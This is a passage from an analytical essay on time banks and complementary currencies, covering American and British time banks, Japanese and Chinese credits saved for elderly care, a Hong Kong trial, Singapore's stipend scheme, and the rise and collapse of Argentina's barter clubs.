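Xu and colleagues interviewed founders and coordinators of the 23 American time banks and described a life cycle. A founder plans and launches the time bank, and at first up to 90% of the recorded hours may go to running it. If enough people join, they begin to trade regularly with each other. When the founder later leaves, either new leaders take over or the time bank becomes "orphaned," the researchers' term for having working software but no coordinator. Old members who know each other may go on trading for a while, but newcomers don't know whom to ask. The Media Time Bank in Pennsylvania, which started in 2011, spent so long looking for new leaders that every offer and request on its website expired, and it closed in 2019.

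Seven of the 23 time banks were inactive when Xu and colleagues contacted them. Two of those had never opened, three had closed within a year, and two had closed after several years. None of the six with fewer than 20 members was running normally at the time of the interviews, while all four with more than 1,000 were. Size may not be what kept the larger ones running, because a time bank that closes in its first year has no chance to grow. Xu and colleagues chose the sample for variety, so it can't be used to estimate a survival rate. Hour Exchange Portland in Maine, which started in 1997, was still running, so time banks can last for many years.

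Records from the time bank in southern Germany that limits its members' debits show a slower decline. It began in the late 1990s, and 192 people traded there between 2010 and 2017. Exchanges rose until about 2013 and then fell. Only 13 people stayed at the center of the trading for most of those years. Others who had been equally active became less central or left, and many newcomers tried it briefly and quit. The average member's age rose from 43 in 2000 to 56 in 2018. A time bank like this can look healthy for a decade because a few dozen people know and help each other, even though almost nobody is likely to replace them.

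Xu and colleagues argue that a short-lived time bank has not necessarily failed. They point out that economists regard the constant opening and closing of companies as a sign of a lively market, while people take the closing of a time bank as proof that the idea doesn't work. Former members may go on helping each other without recording the hours, and some coordinators thought the best time bank would be one its members no longer needed. Members of the Media Time Bank started a free store and a mutual aid group that outlived it. The founder of the Cowry Collective, a time bank in St. Louis that ran from 2009 to 2018, later visited a friend who had put up a sign-up sheet for favors in her apartment building.

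This is a good reply if the purpose is friendship, because friendships don't end when the software shuts down. But Xu and colleagues interviewed organizers, who had reasons to think well of their efforts, and not ordinary members left with unspent credits. Someone with 30 hours saved loses them when the time bank closes, unless former members choose to honor them. That loss matters far more to someone who was counting on the help than to someone with a salary.

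The comparison with companies also overlooks that when a time bank closes, its members usually can't spend their credits at another one, and there may not be another one nearby. When a bakery closes, its customers can use the same money to buy bread from another bakery.

### Effects on isolation, health and material need

In the Cambridgeshire evaluation, Burgess recorded what people did with their hours. They spent the most time attending social events (379 hours), followed by serving in a community café (267). Setting up the time banks took 136 hours and delivering leaflets took 124. Gardening, shopping, laundry and lifts, which a member might otherwise have had to pay for, together came to 286 hours, which was 12% of the total and less than two hours per active member over the whole period.

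Such help could still matter to the person who received it. Nettles six feet high in an 82-year-old woman's front garden had darkened her front room. Two members cleared them in two hours, and after that she could potter in the garden herself. One woman did the ironing for a widow in poor health and in turn got help with plastering that she couldn't have afforded. A man who got a weekly lift to the shops repaired the playgroup's fence.

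Burgess asked members similar questions when they joined and again after they had been active for some time. By then they felt slightly more a part of their community and knew slightly more people to have coffee with. Slightly more of them had jobs, and a few reported better health. Their involvement in other local groups had not changed. Many members had skipped the questions when they joined, so the comparisons cover few people. There was also no comparison group, and people who have just moved to a village will probably know more neighbors a year later whether or not they join a time bank. Burgess warns against crediting the time banks with the changes.

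Elderplan, a New York health insurer, ran a time bank for its elderly members and published results in 2003. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, members seemed less lonely and in better mental health, but the sample was too small for the results to be statistically significant.

The Barcelona accounts offer indirect evidence about isolation because they record who traded with whom. Members had between four and six trading partners on average, but more than a quarter had only one. In the one bank with nearly complete data on age, 35% of the trading relationships of members over 65 were with others over 65, compared with the 25% expected by chance. These members also had significantly fewer partners aged 40 or under than expected. Carnero and colleagues had no information about group events or how lonely members felt, so they could not tell whether members benefited from meeting.

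The help was expensive to organize. Burgess divided £49,000 of funding by the 2,366 hours exchanged and got £21 an hour, more than three times the minimum wage of £6.31. The £49,000 covers only the three surviving time banks and leaves out money spent on the one in the town of March, free rooms, publicity and council staff's time. But costs were falling. Somersham, the oldest of the three, had averaged £34 an hour by March 2013 and £21 by October. The 696 hours its members exchanged between those dates cost about £11.50 each, still well above the minimum wage.

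The county council hoped to recover the grant money by spending less on care. A year in a public care home cost £52,364, so keeping one person out of a home for a year would have saved enough to cover a time bank's grant for more than four years. Burgess found no direct evidence that any of the time banks had done this. She thought savings were possible over a longer period, but demonstrating them would require tracking members for years and comparing them with similar people outside the time banks.

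Valor and Papaoikonomou cite some critics' worry that time banks give governments an excuse to cut public services. They describe a Spanish scheme to which social services sent people they lacked the resources to help. Someone who moves from a public service to a time bank may get kinder help, but she gives up a service she could demand, and her neighbors can refuse to help her.

### British Time Credits

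A British social enterprise called Spice changed the model in 2009 so that people could earn credits from organizations and spend them at businesses. A volunteer who gives an hour to a school, hostel or community group receives a printed note called a Time Credit. She can trade it with another person or use it at a cinema, gym or swimming pool that has agreed to accept it. These businesses mostly donate spare capacity, such as empty cinema seats, which costs them almost nothing to give away. A volunteer with no money can therefore get something of value from a business that doesn't need her work.

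Burgess, in *What is the potential for community currencies to deliver positive public health outcomes?*, studied Time Credits in Wisbech, a poor town in Cambridgeshire where 16 organizations offered them. Volunteers quickly worked out which uses gave the best value. An hour's work would pay for a cinema ticket or an after-school club that cost £1, and they ignored the club. Some complained that spending a credit on something so cheap meant working for less than the minimum wage. Although the currency was meant to value all hours equally, volunteers had come to value credits in pounds, based on what they could buy. Some people saved large piles of notes, and Burgess warned that a black market might develop in which people sold credits for cash.

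People who had rarely volunteered before benefited most, and many of them were unemployed or in poor health. One woman, whom Burgess calls Alice, had not worked for nearly a decade because of illness. She had diabetes and worried that nobody would find her if she collapsed at home. She began volunteering at a school, which later gave her a paid job, and knew the staff would look for her if she didn't turn up. A man who had been in prison used his credits to take his daughter to the cinema, which he and his wife could not otherwise have afforded. People who were already volunteering liked the credits but said they would have carried on without them.

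These accounts come from interviews. The scheme was well established when the study began, and too few volunteers joined during the study for Burgess to measure changes in their health. She had no comparison group and found no direct evidence that volunteers used fewer public services. If their health improved, the volunteering and the company might have been the cause, and the credits might have added little beyond a reason to start.

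The scheme also depended on the goodwill of a few businesses. Volunteers in Wisbech spent most of their credits on the cinema, swimming, and hair and beauty treatments. Three outside organizations provided most of these, and none of them had to keep accepting the notes. Many volunteers could not afford to travel to other towns where they might have spent their credits, and they could not use credits to pay for the bus. Burgess suggested letting volunteers spend some credits on public transport and local food. A bus company might be willing to give away empty seats, but someone would have to pay for the food.

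## Time credits saved for old age in Japan, Nanjing and Hong Kong

In Japan and China, some volunteers help old people now and save the credits to exchange for their own care decades later, whereas a volunteer in Wisbech could spend her credits at the cinema the same week. Japanese savers have redeemed few of their credits, and most of the Chinese schemes are too new for many savers to have tried redeeming theirs.

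### Who owes the care

Suppose Keiko, who is 62, spends 100 hours helping Mr. Sato, who is 85 and too frail to help other members. If she needs help at 82, Mr. Sato will be dead, and her helpers will be people who are about 42 today, none of whom has promised her anything. She has only the organizer's promise to find somebody, which is worthless if the organizer has closed by then. If it is still open but can't recruit volunteers, it can keep the promise only if it has a reserve or tax revenue to hire a carer.

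In a neighborhood time bank, Mr. Sato would go into debit and repay the hours by helping someone else later. Since he can't repay them, the organizer has to turn him away, charge him money or give him the hours for free. If he pays money or gets the hours free, no debit offsets Keiko's 100 credits. Credits like hers accumulate as long as volunteers earn them faster than savers spend them.

### Mizushima's labor bank and Fureai Kippu

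Teruko Mizushima founded the Volunteer Labour Bank in Osaka in 1973, several years before Edgar Cahn began his experiments. Hayashi (2012), in *Japan's Fureai Kippu Time-banking in Elderly Care*, calls it the world's first time bank. Mizushima recruited mainly housewives, who earned "love currency" by the hour. She argued that labor outside the market, unlike money, could not lose value through inflation. By 1992 the bank had 4,000 members in 326 branches.

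Members could get help only by spending love currency. Frail members who ran out could not earn more, and many healthy members had nothing to spend it on because they had no relatives who needed help. Mizushima died in 1996, and by 2003 only a few hundred members in 36 branches were still trading. They exchanged 1,234 hours that year. Hayashi attributes the decline mainly to the loss of the founder, but thinks the currency rule may have mattered as much.

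In the 1980s Japan's public home care reached only the worst-off old people living alone, so volunteers in the cities, most of them middle-aged housewives, formed new groups to help others. At first they worked for nothing, but many old people were embarrassed to accept favors they couldn't return, and the groups had expenses, so they began to charge small fees and pass some of the money to the volunteers. Many volunteers disliked being paid, however, and some users treated them as hired staff. Groups in Tokyo and Kobe then offered volunteers time credits in place of some or all of the cash. Since 1992 promoters have called such schemes Fureai Kippu, or "ticket for a caring relationship."

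Organizers handled users' fees in three ways. Some kept the whole fee and credited the volunteer with an hour for each hour of help. Others let the volunteer choose between the credit and cash. A third group required volunteers to bank a certain number of hours and paid them cash for the rest. By 2008 more than two-thirds of the schemes kept the whole fee. This helped their finances, but the money mostly covered running costs, so they owed an hour of future help for each hour credited and set nothing aside to provide it.

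The number of branches grew from 113 in 1992 to 302 in 1998. Local governments, welfare councils and cooperatives ran about half of them and could afford paid staff. Growth slowed after the Japanese government introduced compulsory long-term care insurance in 2000. Everyone aged 40 or over contributes, and people over 65 can claim care if assessors find they need it. Users initially paid 10% of the cost, or about £1.70 for an hour of home help, while Fureai Kippu groups charged £6 to £8. Most of the groups' users were pensioners with modest incomes who had no credits and paid cash. Many of them switched to the insurance, but most volunteers stayed. Demand recovered somewhat after the government tightened the insurance rules in 2005.

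There were an estimated 391 branches in 2012, though some may have been inactive. A separate count of operating organizations fell from 132 in 2005 to 95 in 2008, when Japan had about 34,000 providers of insured home care. Kobayashi and colleagues report that organizers now rarely launch either kind of scheme.

The insurance gave old people a right to care that did not depend on having volunteered, at a fraction of the price. It is hard to tell how much each mattered to them. Fureai Kippu had depended on fees from users with pensions, so its growth in the 1990s is not evidence that credits alone can pay for care.

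### Japanese guarantees

Japanese savers worried about whether anyone would honor their credits, so many organizations set an exchange rate and promised cash on request. This was risky for an organization that had spent its fees. For example, if it owes 10,000 hours at £4 each and has £15,000 in the bank, it can pay for only 3,750 of them, and savers who suspect a shortfall have a reason to ask for their cash before others do. Keiichi Takahata, who founded the Nippon Active Life Club, told Hayashi that he had seen many organizations with convertible credits go bankrupt or face threats of legal action.

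Takahata's club, the largest Fureai Kippu organization, refuses to convert credits into money. Tsutomu Hotta, who coined the name Fureai Kippu, also thought credits should have no monetary value. He wanted organizers to promise only that they would make every effort to provide care, as long as members could meet the need. This promise cannot bankrupt the organizer, because the saver bears the loss if volunteers run short.

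### Nanjing's public scheme

The city government organizes time banking in Nanjing. The Yaohua neighborhood opened a time bank in 2014, and the city launched a common platform in 2019. Volunteers use an app to accept requests from old people for help such as meal deliveries, company at a hospital appointment or assistance with a phone, and they earn one coin an hour. They can withdraw the coins when they turn 60 or become disabled, or transfer them to parents and other immediate relatives, according to Legal Daily's *“时间银行”亟须法治为跨期信用托底* (November 2026).

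Nanjing also issues hours to priority groups of old people, who can ask for help without having earned any. The Nanjing Municipal Government's 2022 notice, *市政府办公厅关于进一步完善我市养老服务“时间银行”体系建设的通知*, describes a dedicated fund that receives money from public budgets. The city's charity federation manages the fund and raises donations. Volunteers who close their accounts can get a one-off payment at a set rate, according to Nanjing Daily's *南京市注册志愿者9.4万人，存储服务时间92万小时* (2026). The credits thus have more financial backing than those of a Japanese charity, although a future city government could change the rules.

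Volunteers also get rewards long before they turn 60. Under the 2022 notice, they earn one star at 100 hours and five at 1,500, and those who have given enough time get discounts on parks and public transport. Each star adds four points to an application for household registration in the city. One student had saved 86 hours by teaching old people to use smartphones. She cannot withdraw them for about 40 years, but she told Legal Daily that she had joined because the hours counted toward her degree.

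By June 2026 the scheme had 94,000 registered volunteers, up from just over 60,000 in January 2023 (CGTN, 2023). They had stored 920,000 hours, an average of slightly less than 10 hours each after up to seven years. Some had given far more, such as Xia Guoying, 81, who has given 375 hours since 2020, mostly by delivering meals, keeping people company and teaching them to use their phones.

Nanjing can afford to guarantee its time credits at present because volunteers have saved so few, an average of ten hours each. The city's long-term care insurance pays agencies 50 yuan for an hour of home care, according to the Nanjing Healthcare Security Bureau's *关于调整长期护理保险有关政策的通知* (2024). At that price, the average volunteer's savings would buy 500 yuan worth of care, and the city could cover every stored hour for 46 million yuan. The Nanjinger's *Nanjing Time Bank Offers Elderly Respite* reports that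 the city has 195,000 disabled or semi-disabled old people. If volunteers divided the stored hours equally among them, each would get less than five hours in total.

Other Chinese cities have made larger promises. Beijing's government said in 2022 that volunteers with 10,000 coins could live in government-funded nursing homes (Wang, Sun and Yao, 2022, *Time bank promotes elderly care in China*). A volunteer giving ten hours a week would need about 19 years to earn that many.

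In March 2026 the Ministry of Civil Affairs and ten other national agencies issued China's first nationwide policy on mutual help in elderly care. The agencies want care facilities that offer mutual help to cover at least 70% of urban and rural communities by 2030. Where local governments have the means, the policy encourages them to set up unified systems for recording hours and to insure volunteers against accidents.

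### What a saved hour is worth

In November 2026 Legal Daily asked a lawyer, Lu Dingliang, and a law professor, Shen Jianfeng, what might stop savers from getting their hours back. Many of the problems were already known from *论时间银行互助养老模式的信用风险及纾解* (Liu and Guo, 2024), which lists low public trust, the unequal value of different kinds of labor and the long wait for redemption.

The lawyer questioned whether an hour of chatting should earn the same credit as an hour of nursing a disabled person. The equal-hour rule causes more trouble here than in a neighborhood time bank because savers wait so long to spend their hours. The student in Nanjing earned her 86 hours by giving phone lessons, but at eighty she may want to spend them on help with bathing and dressing. If most volunteers choose light work and most savers later need heavy work, there can be too little heavy care even when the hours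 earned match the hours owed. Equal credit also gives nurses and other skilled workers a reason not to join.

Lu Dingliang proposed awarding more points for difficult or skilled work. This would attract some nurses, but if an hour of nursing earned 3 coins and savers could still exchange each coin for an hour of any care, the scheme would owe three hours of care for every hour of nursing it received. To avoid this, it would have to charge savers 3 coins for an hour of nursing. Someone would also have to set that rate, as Owen's valuers had to decide what a coat was worth.

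Moving house is another risk. Nanjing's coins are valid throughout the city, but many communities elsewhere set their own rules, and savers who move away may lose all their credits. Both experts wanted credits to be portable. The lawyer called for common rules and a clearing system, which would also have to settle who compensates whom. If the student moves to Shanghai and retires there, volunteers in Shanghai will owe her 86 hours for help she gave to old people in Nanjing. Cities that attract young workers would accumulate these debts unless the cities that had received the help compensated them.

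Lawyers also disagree about whether a time coin is a debt or only a record of volunteering. If it is a debt, a saver might be able to sue the organizer when no carer comes; otherwise, she might get no more than a certificate. Lu Dingliang wanted local rules to settle this, and a government redemption fund to protect savers if a platform shuts down. But he warned organizers against promising cash returns, and Shen feared that badly designed schemes could turn into disguised employment or fundraising. The more enforceable a credit becomes, the more it resembles a wage or an investment, which the law regulates much more strictly than volunteering.

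### How many credits people have redeemed

The best figures come from the Nippon Active Life Club, which had more than 30,000 members. In 2010, according to Hayashi, 12,367 of them earned 198,091 hours of credit. Users paid for 108,624 of those hours in cash, and the club itself covered 78,919, mostly for office work and training. Users paid for only 10,548 hours, or 5%, with credits. Nearly all of that help went to the savers themselves. Relatives received 520 hours, although the chance to earn care for parents living far away was one of the club's main attractions.

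By then members had saved 1,678,210 credits, and they redeemed 0.6% of them that year. At that pace, using them all would take about 159 years. If members had claimed all their credits at once, they would have needed 14 years to provide the care at their 2010 rate, even if they had helped nobody else. A 1996 survey of Fureai Kippu schemes also found that savers had redeemed less than 5% of the credits they had ever accumulated.

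Chinese figures are scarcer. In Shanghai, the Putuo District Civil Affairs Bureau recorded 140,517 coins and just over 1,500 redemptions, or one for every 94 coins. Volunteers redeemed the coins for traditional Chinese therapies and housekeeping. *Examining the role of intrinsic and extrinsic cues from service requirement narratives* (2024) reports that members of a time bank in Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, had made 139,386 posts and completed 89,576 services by the end of 2021. Perhaps a third of requests had therefore gone unmet.

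Nanjing Daily gives no total for the hours redeemed in Nanjing. The city's volunteers have completed 1.47 million orders and stored 920,000 hours, but the difference is not a reliable measure of redemptions because many orders take less than an hour (Xia's averaged 50 minutes). Some people have drawn on their savings. A 74-year-old woman who had been volunteering since 2019 told Legal Daily that when she had a high fever this year, a volunteer came quickly and took her to the hospital.

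In Yaohua, volunteers can also exchange hours for goods. One account holder, Zhao Xiuying, once had more than 3,000 hours and traded some for groceries. By 2022, according to Wang and colleagues, Yaohua's 7,666 account holders had saved about 420,000 hours, an average of 55 each, and made more than 690,000 trades. That average is over five times the city's. Being able to spend hours immediately may have encouraged people to earn more, but Yaohua's time bank is older than the city's and may count hours differently.

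Most savers in Nanjing are too young to withdraw credits, but age doesn't explain why so few were withdrawn in Japan, where many savers were eligible. Few Japanese volunteers seem to have joined for the credits. In a 1993 survey of 1,266 volunteers in mutual help groups, 9% were preparing for their own future care and 13% gave money as their main motive. Several told Hayashi that they would rather stay healthy and never use their credits. One woman of 83 who lived alone had saved over 10,000 hours. She also hoped not to need them but said they gave her "peace of mind," although she can rely on them only if other savers are equally reluctant to redeem theirs.

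### When fewer helpers follow

Suppose 1,000 people in a town each volunteer for 500 hours during their sixties, or about an hour a week. They save 500,000 hours of credits and expect to use them in their eighties. Because birth rates have fallen, only 600 people are in their sixties by then. If each of them also volunteers for 500 hours, they supply 300,000 hours, enough to redeem only 60% of the credits.

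The town could make up the missing 200,000 hours by having each of the 600 give 833 hours instead of 500, or about an hour and 36 minutes a week. It could also hire carers for those hours, which would cost 10 million yuan at Nanjing's insurance rate. Or it could redeem each credit for only 36 minutes of help, which would break the promise of an hour for an hour.

Care can't be stored, so people who save hours in a time bank still depend on someone to provide it in the year they need it. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *上海市民政局关于本市推行“养老服务时间银行”项目的通知* (2021) accordingly describes time banking as a transfer between generations. A public pension financed by current workers has the same weakness, but a pensioner can buy care from a company, a migrant or, in future, a machine, while someone with saved hours needs a volunteer nearby.

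If savers in the town never redeem 40% of their credits, the 600 helpers can cover the rest and nobody notices the shortage. In Japanese schemes, a much larger share of credits has gone unredeemed, yet the schemes have still had difficulty finding helpers. Hayashi reports that in many organizations the frail members greatly outnumber the active ones. The Nippon Active Life Club still had plenty of helpers in 2010, but its membership fell that year for the first time. One of its executives blamed government increases in the retirement and pension ages, which kept healthy people in their sixties at work.

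Automation could relieve this shortage of helpers. If machines did most paid work, people in their forties and fifties could volunteer too, and the town might have more helpers than it needed despite low birth rates. But savers without wages or pensions would be far more likely to redeem their credits, because they would have no other way to pay for care. Unredeemed credits have protected the scheme so far, and it would lose that protection.

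### Whether credits encourage volunteering

In *Promoting Late-Life Volunteering With Timebanking*, Lu, Chui and colleagues (2024) tested whether time credits give people a reason to volunteer. They recruited people aged 50 and over through community centers in six Hong Kong districts. Volunteers in three districts earned time credits, while those in the other three volunteered as usual. The study began in early 2021 and lasted a year. The researchers analyzed 116 people with credits and 114 without, combining volunteer hours recorded on an app with hours participants reported volunteering elsewhere.

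Both groups started at about 1.8 hours of volunteering a week. After a year, weekly hours had risen by 1.37 more in the group with credits than in the group without them (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 2.54). Volunteers with credits also became more likely to say they would volunteer in the next three months. But credits did not raise the share of people who did any volunteering, so they seem to have influenced people who were already willing.

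The evidence for even this effect is weak. Lu and colleagues assigned credits by district rather than to individuals at random, so livelier community centers in the three credit districts could have produced the same result. The group with credits was younger, and more of its members were already volunteering at the start, although the analysis adjusted for age and experience. It also lost 35% of its recruits, compared with 25% in the other group. If the least enthusiastic left, the credits would look more effective than they were. On the other hand, the pandemic reduced opportunities to volunteer, which the researchers think may have hidden part of the effect.

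Each credit was worth HK$20 (about US$2.60) in rewards such as day trips, cookies and restaurant coupons, rather than care in old age. The rewards became available halfway through the year. About 22% of the group used rewards themselves, and these people volunteered about two hours a week more than the others, possibly because people who volunteer more have more credits to spend. In interviews, volunteers said they valued the rewards as recognition, and some hadn't claimed any because they didn't want to seem greedy. The study can't show whether a promise of care decades later would motivate people more or less than these rewards.

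### Paying volunteers now

Some governments reward older volunteers immediately instead of owing them care later. In 2007, Japanese local authorities began letting older volunteers use credits to pay their long-term care insurance premiums. Forty authorities had joined by 2011, and Yokohama's scheme attracted 4,000 volunteers in less than a year. The insurance already entitles these volunteers to care, so their security in old age does not depend on future volunteers.

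Singapore announced a simpler scheme, Age Well Kakis, on October 30, 2026. People aged 50 and over will deliver meals, accompany others to medical appointments and help at activity centers for a stipend in cash or vouchers. Over two years, the health ministry expects about 16,500 volunteers and up to 700,000 opportunities to help (Yap, 2026, *Up to 700,000 volunteer opportunities for seniors to help seniors; stipend provided*). That is up to about 42 per volunteer, or fewer than two a month, and many of the tasks should take about an hour.

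A Singaporean volunteer can spend a cash stipend on food the next day, and keeps what she has earned if the scheme closes or she moves abroad. But she earns no claim on care at eighty, so she will have to rely on savings, family or the state. Funding for the stipends runs only until July 31, 2028.

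## Argentina's barter clubs

Many members of Argentina's barter clubs depended on their credits for food, unlike the volunteers in Nanjing and Japan. The clubs began in 1995 with about 25 neighbors and had perhaps 2.5 million members by May 2002, when more than a fifth of Argentina's workforce had no job. Members traded food, clothes and services for paper notes called créditos, which the organizers printed. Half the clubs closed before the end of 2002.

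### From exchange cards to paper notes

The first club met in a garage in Bernal, south of Buenos Aires. Saiag (2013), in *Le trueque argentin ou la question du fédéralisme monétaire (1995-2002)*, reconstructed its history from the founders' accounts, interviews and a network bulletin. The founders, Carlos de Sanzo, Rubén Ravera and Horacio Covas, ran an environmental group. Neighbors brought surplus food and other homemade goods, and the organizers recorded on each person's card the value of what they brought and what they took. Someone who brought jam worth 10 créditos and left with bread worth 6 had 4 to spend the following week. This was a form of mutual credit. A crédito was nominally worth one peso, which was then worth one US dollar.

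As more people joined, the bookkeeping became too much work, and in late 1996 the clubs switched from cards to notes. Each new member received 50 créditos. The notes were easier to use, but they weakened members' obligations. If a member spent the 50 créditos and never brought anything to sell, no card recorded the debit, and the notes stayed in circulation.

By May 1997 the founders' network, the Red Global de Trueque (Global Barter Network), had divided into regional zones. Each zone printed its own notes, which members could spend anywhere in the network. If one zone printed too many, its prices rose, and members from other zones who had transport took their goods there to sell, leaving less to buy in their own zones. In a similar network in the province of Córdoba, two zones eventually refused the notes of the other two. The Global Network's zones agreed to issue at most 100 créditos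 per member and to show their accounts to a joint commission.

The founders fell out with the other zones over these rules. They had begun supplying notes to anyone who wanted to open a club, charging 3 pesos for each new member's 50 créditos, which cost about 20 centavos to print. Other organizers accused them of profiteering and of printing more notes than they reported. In September 2000 the founders walked out of a commission meeting rather than explain their accounts. By April 2001 the clubs had split into three national networks. The founders kept the Global Network and took sole control of printing its notes, the western suburbs of Buenos Aires formed the West Zone Network, and most of the remaining zones formed the Solidarity Network, which kept the old rules.

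### How many people took part

Nobody took a census of the clubs. The usual figure of 2.5 million participants comes from a May 2002 article by Ovalles, of the research center Nueva Mayoría. His figure a year earlier was 600,000. Saiag treats both as rough orders of magnitude because Ovalles did not explain how he reached them. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network* (Valente 2002), Ravera says the clubs had nearly 3 million members at their peak and supported around 10 million people, counting families. He also puts the number of clubs at 8,000, while *Argentina's Parallel Currency* (Gómez 2009) gives 4,700. It is also uncertain whether the 2.5 million refers to people or households, since Gómez's *Governance and sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems* describes them as households in one place and as participants in another.

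The organizers' figures are probably too high. Some people joined several clubs to collect the starting notes more than once, and a count of memberships would include them each time. With 2.5 million members in 5,000 clubs, the average club would have had 500, yet in 2004 Gómez classed clubs with more than 200 as large. The clubs had shrunk by then, so the comparison is only suggestive. But even a million members would have been one Argentine in 37, and twice the number that the world's time banks claim today.

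### What members traded and how they priced it

The clubs first attracted people whom Argentine researchers called the new poor, such as shopkeepers, teachers, bank clerks and skilled workers who had lost their jobs or much of their income in the 1990s. At least 70% of members were women, according to *The institutionalisation of currency circuits in Argentina (1998-2005)* (2018). Members sold bread, knitwear and handmade dolls, or things they had bought in better years, including fur coats. Dentists, architects and electricians offered their services, and a few people traded cars and land. But nobody could pay for electricity, water or petrol in créditos, so members still needed some pesos.

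The best evidence on prices dates from 2004, after the collapse. *Price Setting Mechanisms in Complementary Currencies in Argentina's Redes de Trueque* (Gómez, 2015) compares three large clubs that used the same notes and lay within an hour of each other. A kilo of flour cost 10 or 11 créditos at Cuartel IX and 22 to 28 at La Aceitera. The crédito had no fixed exchange rate with the peso, so sellers had to work out prices themselves.

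Grocery sellers usually set their prices first, and the other sellers followed. Many had bought the groceries with pesos at a supermarket, while about a third had received them free from charities, relatives or the state. People who baked bread or made pizza dough charged the cost of their ingredients plus roughly 25% for their work. People selling used clothes either copied their neighbors' prices or asked for enough to buy the food they wanted. One woman hoped to exchange a pair of jeans for a bottle of cooking oil, but the oil seller did not want them, so the woman decided to sell the jeans for whatever she could get.

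Some sellers kept their prices low out of sympathy. An elderly woman with diabetes sold the oil and sugar from her municipal food box for less than the going rate, because she had got them free and other people had children to feed. Just over half the participants said they took other people's needs into account, while a quarter thought the clubs were a business like any other.

An hour's work bought much less food in the clubs than outside. At La Aceitera, an hour of babysitting bought three-quarters of a kilo of sugar, compared with 2 kilos in the ordinary economy, and an hour of gardening bought 1 kilo instead of 3. When the researchers pointed this out, members said that their customers could not afford more, and one added that earning some créditos was better than staying at home depressed.

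### Why food ran short

Groceries were scarce in the clubs from the beginning, while used clothes often went unsold. Higher prices did little to correct this. Suppose a man with a small wage buys sugar at a supermarket and sells it at a club for créditos, which he spends on haircuts and trousers. If the club price of sugar doubles, he can afford twice as many haircuts and trousers, but he doesn't need them, and he can't use créditos to buy more sugar at the supermarket. He may even bring less sugar, since half as much now pays for everything he wants. Shops in Ithaca also had trouble spending surplus HOURS, but most of their customers had dollars too.

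The shortage affected services too. In clubs where most members had been poor for years, many offered cleaning and gardening, which nobody wanted. Plumbers and electricians were in demand, but neither they nor their customers had pesos for pipes and wire. The researcher Fabiana Leoni, whom Gómez cites, called this the "dictatorship of homogeneity." These clubs needed better-off members to bring in flour and other materials from outside, and those members relied on others to turn the flour into bread.

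One trader, a woman who baked pastries, gave a man in a low-paid job a list of the ingredients she needed. He bought them for 6 pesos and exchanged them for a tray of pastries that would have cost him 9 pesos in a bakery. She had enough ingredients left to bake more for sale, and estimated that her labor on a tray earned her the equivalent of 3 pesos. Baking was her main source of income, but it depended on someone else having a wage.

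Some coordinators charged an entrance fee in pesos and used it to buy groceries, which they sold cheaply. Cuartel IX did this, but traders bought its flour for 10 créditos and resold it at La Aceitera two days later for 28. Coordinators also pressed sellers to lower their prices, so some sellers took their groceries to clubs with less active coordinators.

Fernando Sampayo, a former businessman who led the West Zone Network, found a flour mill that owed taxes to a town. The town let the mill pay in flour and passed the flour to the network, whose members maintained public spaces and baked bread for schools in return. The network sold the flour in its clubs. Its mechanics also built five working trucks from broken-down municipal ones and let local governments use them for ten hours a week. Sampayo overcame the shortage partly by finding an outside buyer for his members' work. But the flour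 was available because the town could tax the mill, a power no club had.

### What members gained

Colacelli and Blackburn (2009) surveyed individuals in 2002 and 2003 and found, in *Secondary currency*, that people were more willing to accept créditos when pesos were scarce, when créditos were relatively cheap and easy to use, and when they were less able to trade on their own. This suggests that people turned to the clubs because they had trouble earning pesos, not mainly because they liked the idea of an alternative economy. In Gómez's survey, only 11% of participants saw the clubs as an economy with a shared ideology or morality.

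Users gained the equivalent of more than 15% of the average Argentine's monthly income. This would have been a substantial help to someone with no wage, though far less than an ordinary income. Colacelli and Blackburn estimated that the clubs added 0.6% to national output, excluding trade in used goods. Output had fallen by about 20% between 1998 and 2002, so the clubs made up for roughly a thirtieth of the loss.

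### The collapse of 2002

In December 2001 the government limited bank withdrawals, and in January it abandoned the peso's peg to the dollar. People who had been poor for years joined the clubs in large numbers, many with nothing to sell. Organizers had required new members to take a course and have a product or service to offer, but they relaxed these rules because people were desperate. Many newcomers spent their 50 créditos and produced nothing.

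Some coordinators made matters worse by using créditos to pay themselves wages, hire staff and give presents to friends and local politicians. Gómez notes that the geographer Peter North also found abuses by coordinators in the large clubs. In the second quarter of 2002, forgers began selling fake notes in bulk, some of them from kiosks near the clubs' entrances, and buying a pack took less effort than baking bread to trade.

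In one club, the price of a liter of cooking oil rose from 1 crédito in December 2001 to 3,500 a year later. Cecilia Vázquez, who sold cakes, told Valente that she had been doing well until she could no longer buy ingredients with her créditos, "because there was nothing to buy." She began spending her pesos instead.

The Global Network's leaders responded by recalling their notes and replacing genuine ones with a new issue. Because they regarded large holdings as hoarding, they gave people with large holdings proportionately less and capped the total any member could receive. One member, Graciela Parvis, told a network representative at a public meeting that she had earned her notes by working and that the exchange was a swindle, like the government's limits on bank withdrawals or worse. Many members later gave this episode as their reason for leaving or trading less.

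Gómez estimates that half of the about 5,000 clubs open in April 2002 had closed by December, and that only 1,000 were still open in July 2003. Ravera also found a steep fall, to a million participants by November 2002, of whom 250,000 traded regularly.

### Why the clubs collapsed

The barter clubs began losing members before the economy recovered, so the recovery did not start their decline. Saiag dates the fall in membership to between May and early September 2002, while the main economic indicators did not improve until the end of that year. The return of ordinary jobs after 2003 more plausibly explains why the clubs did not regain their members.

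Rising peso prices cannot explain much of the inflation either. They rose by 41% over 2002, and they rose fastest in April, before members began to leave.

Forgery and over-issue are harder to assess because nobody knows how many notes there were. The Global Network's leaders estimated in October 2002 that 90% of the notes in circulation were fake, but other organizers had accused them of printing too many, so they had a motive to blame forgers. If their estimate was right, forgery had multiplied the supply of notes by ten. If the amount of goods on sale had also fallen by nine-tenths, there would have been a hundred times as many notes for each item, and prices would have risen about a hundredfold. That would more than explain Ravera's report that prices rose up to 40 times, but not a further 35-fold increase in the price of cooking oil. The organizers may have printed many more genuine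 notes, or oil may have become scarcer than other goods. Members may also have rushed to spend their créditos before the notes lost more value.

Saiag emphasizes this last possibility. He argues that over-issue had begun by 1999 and forgery by January 2002, yet membership kept growing until May, so neither can explain such a sudden collapse without a loss of confidence. This argument is weaker if forgery became widespread only in the second quarter, as Gómez reports. Prices can also rise slowly before people decide that a currency is worthless. Still, the recall of notes in July and August gave members a good reason to distrust the organizers when the clubs were already shrinking.

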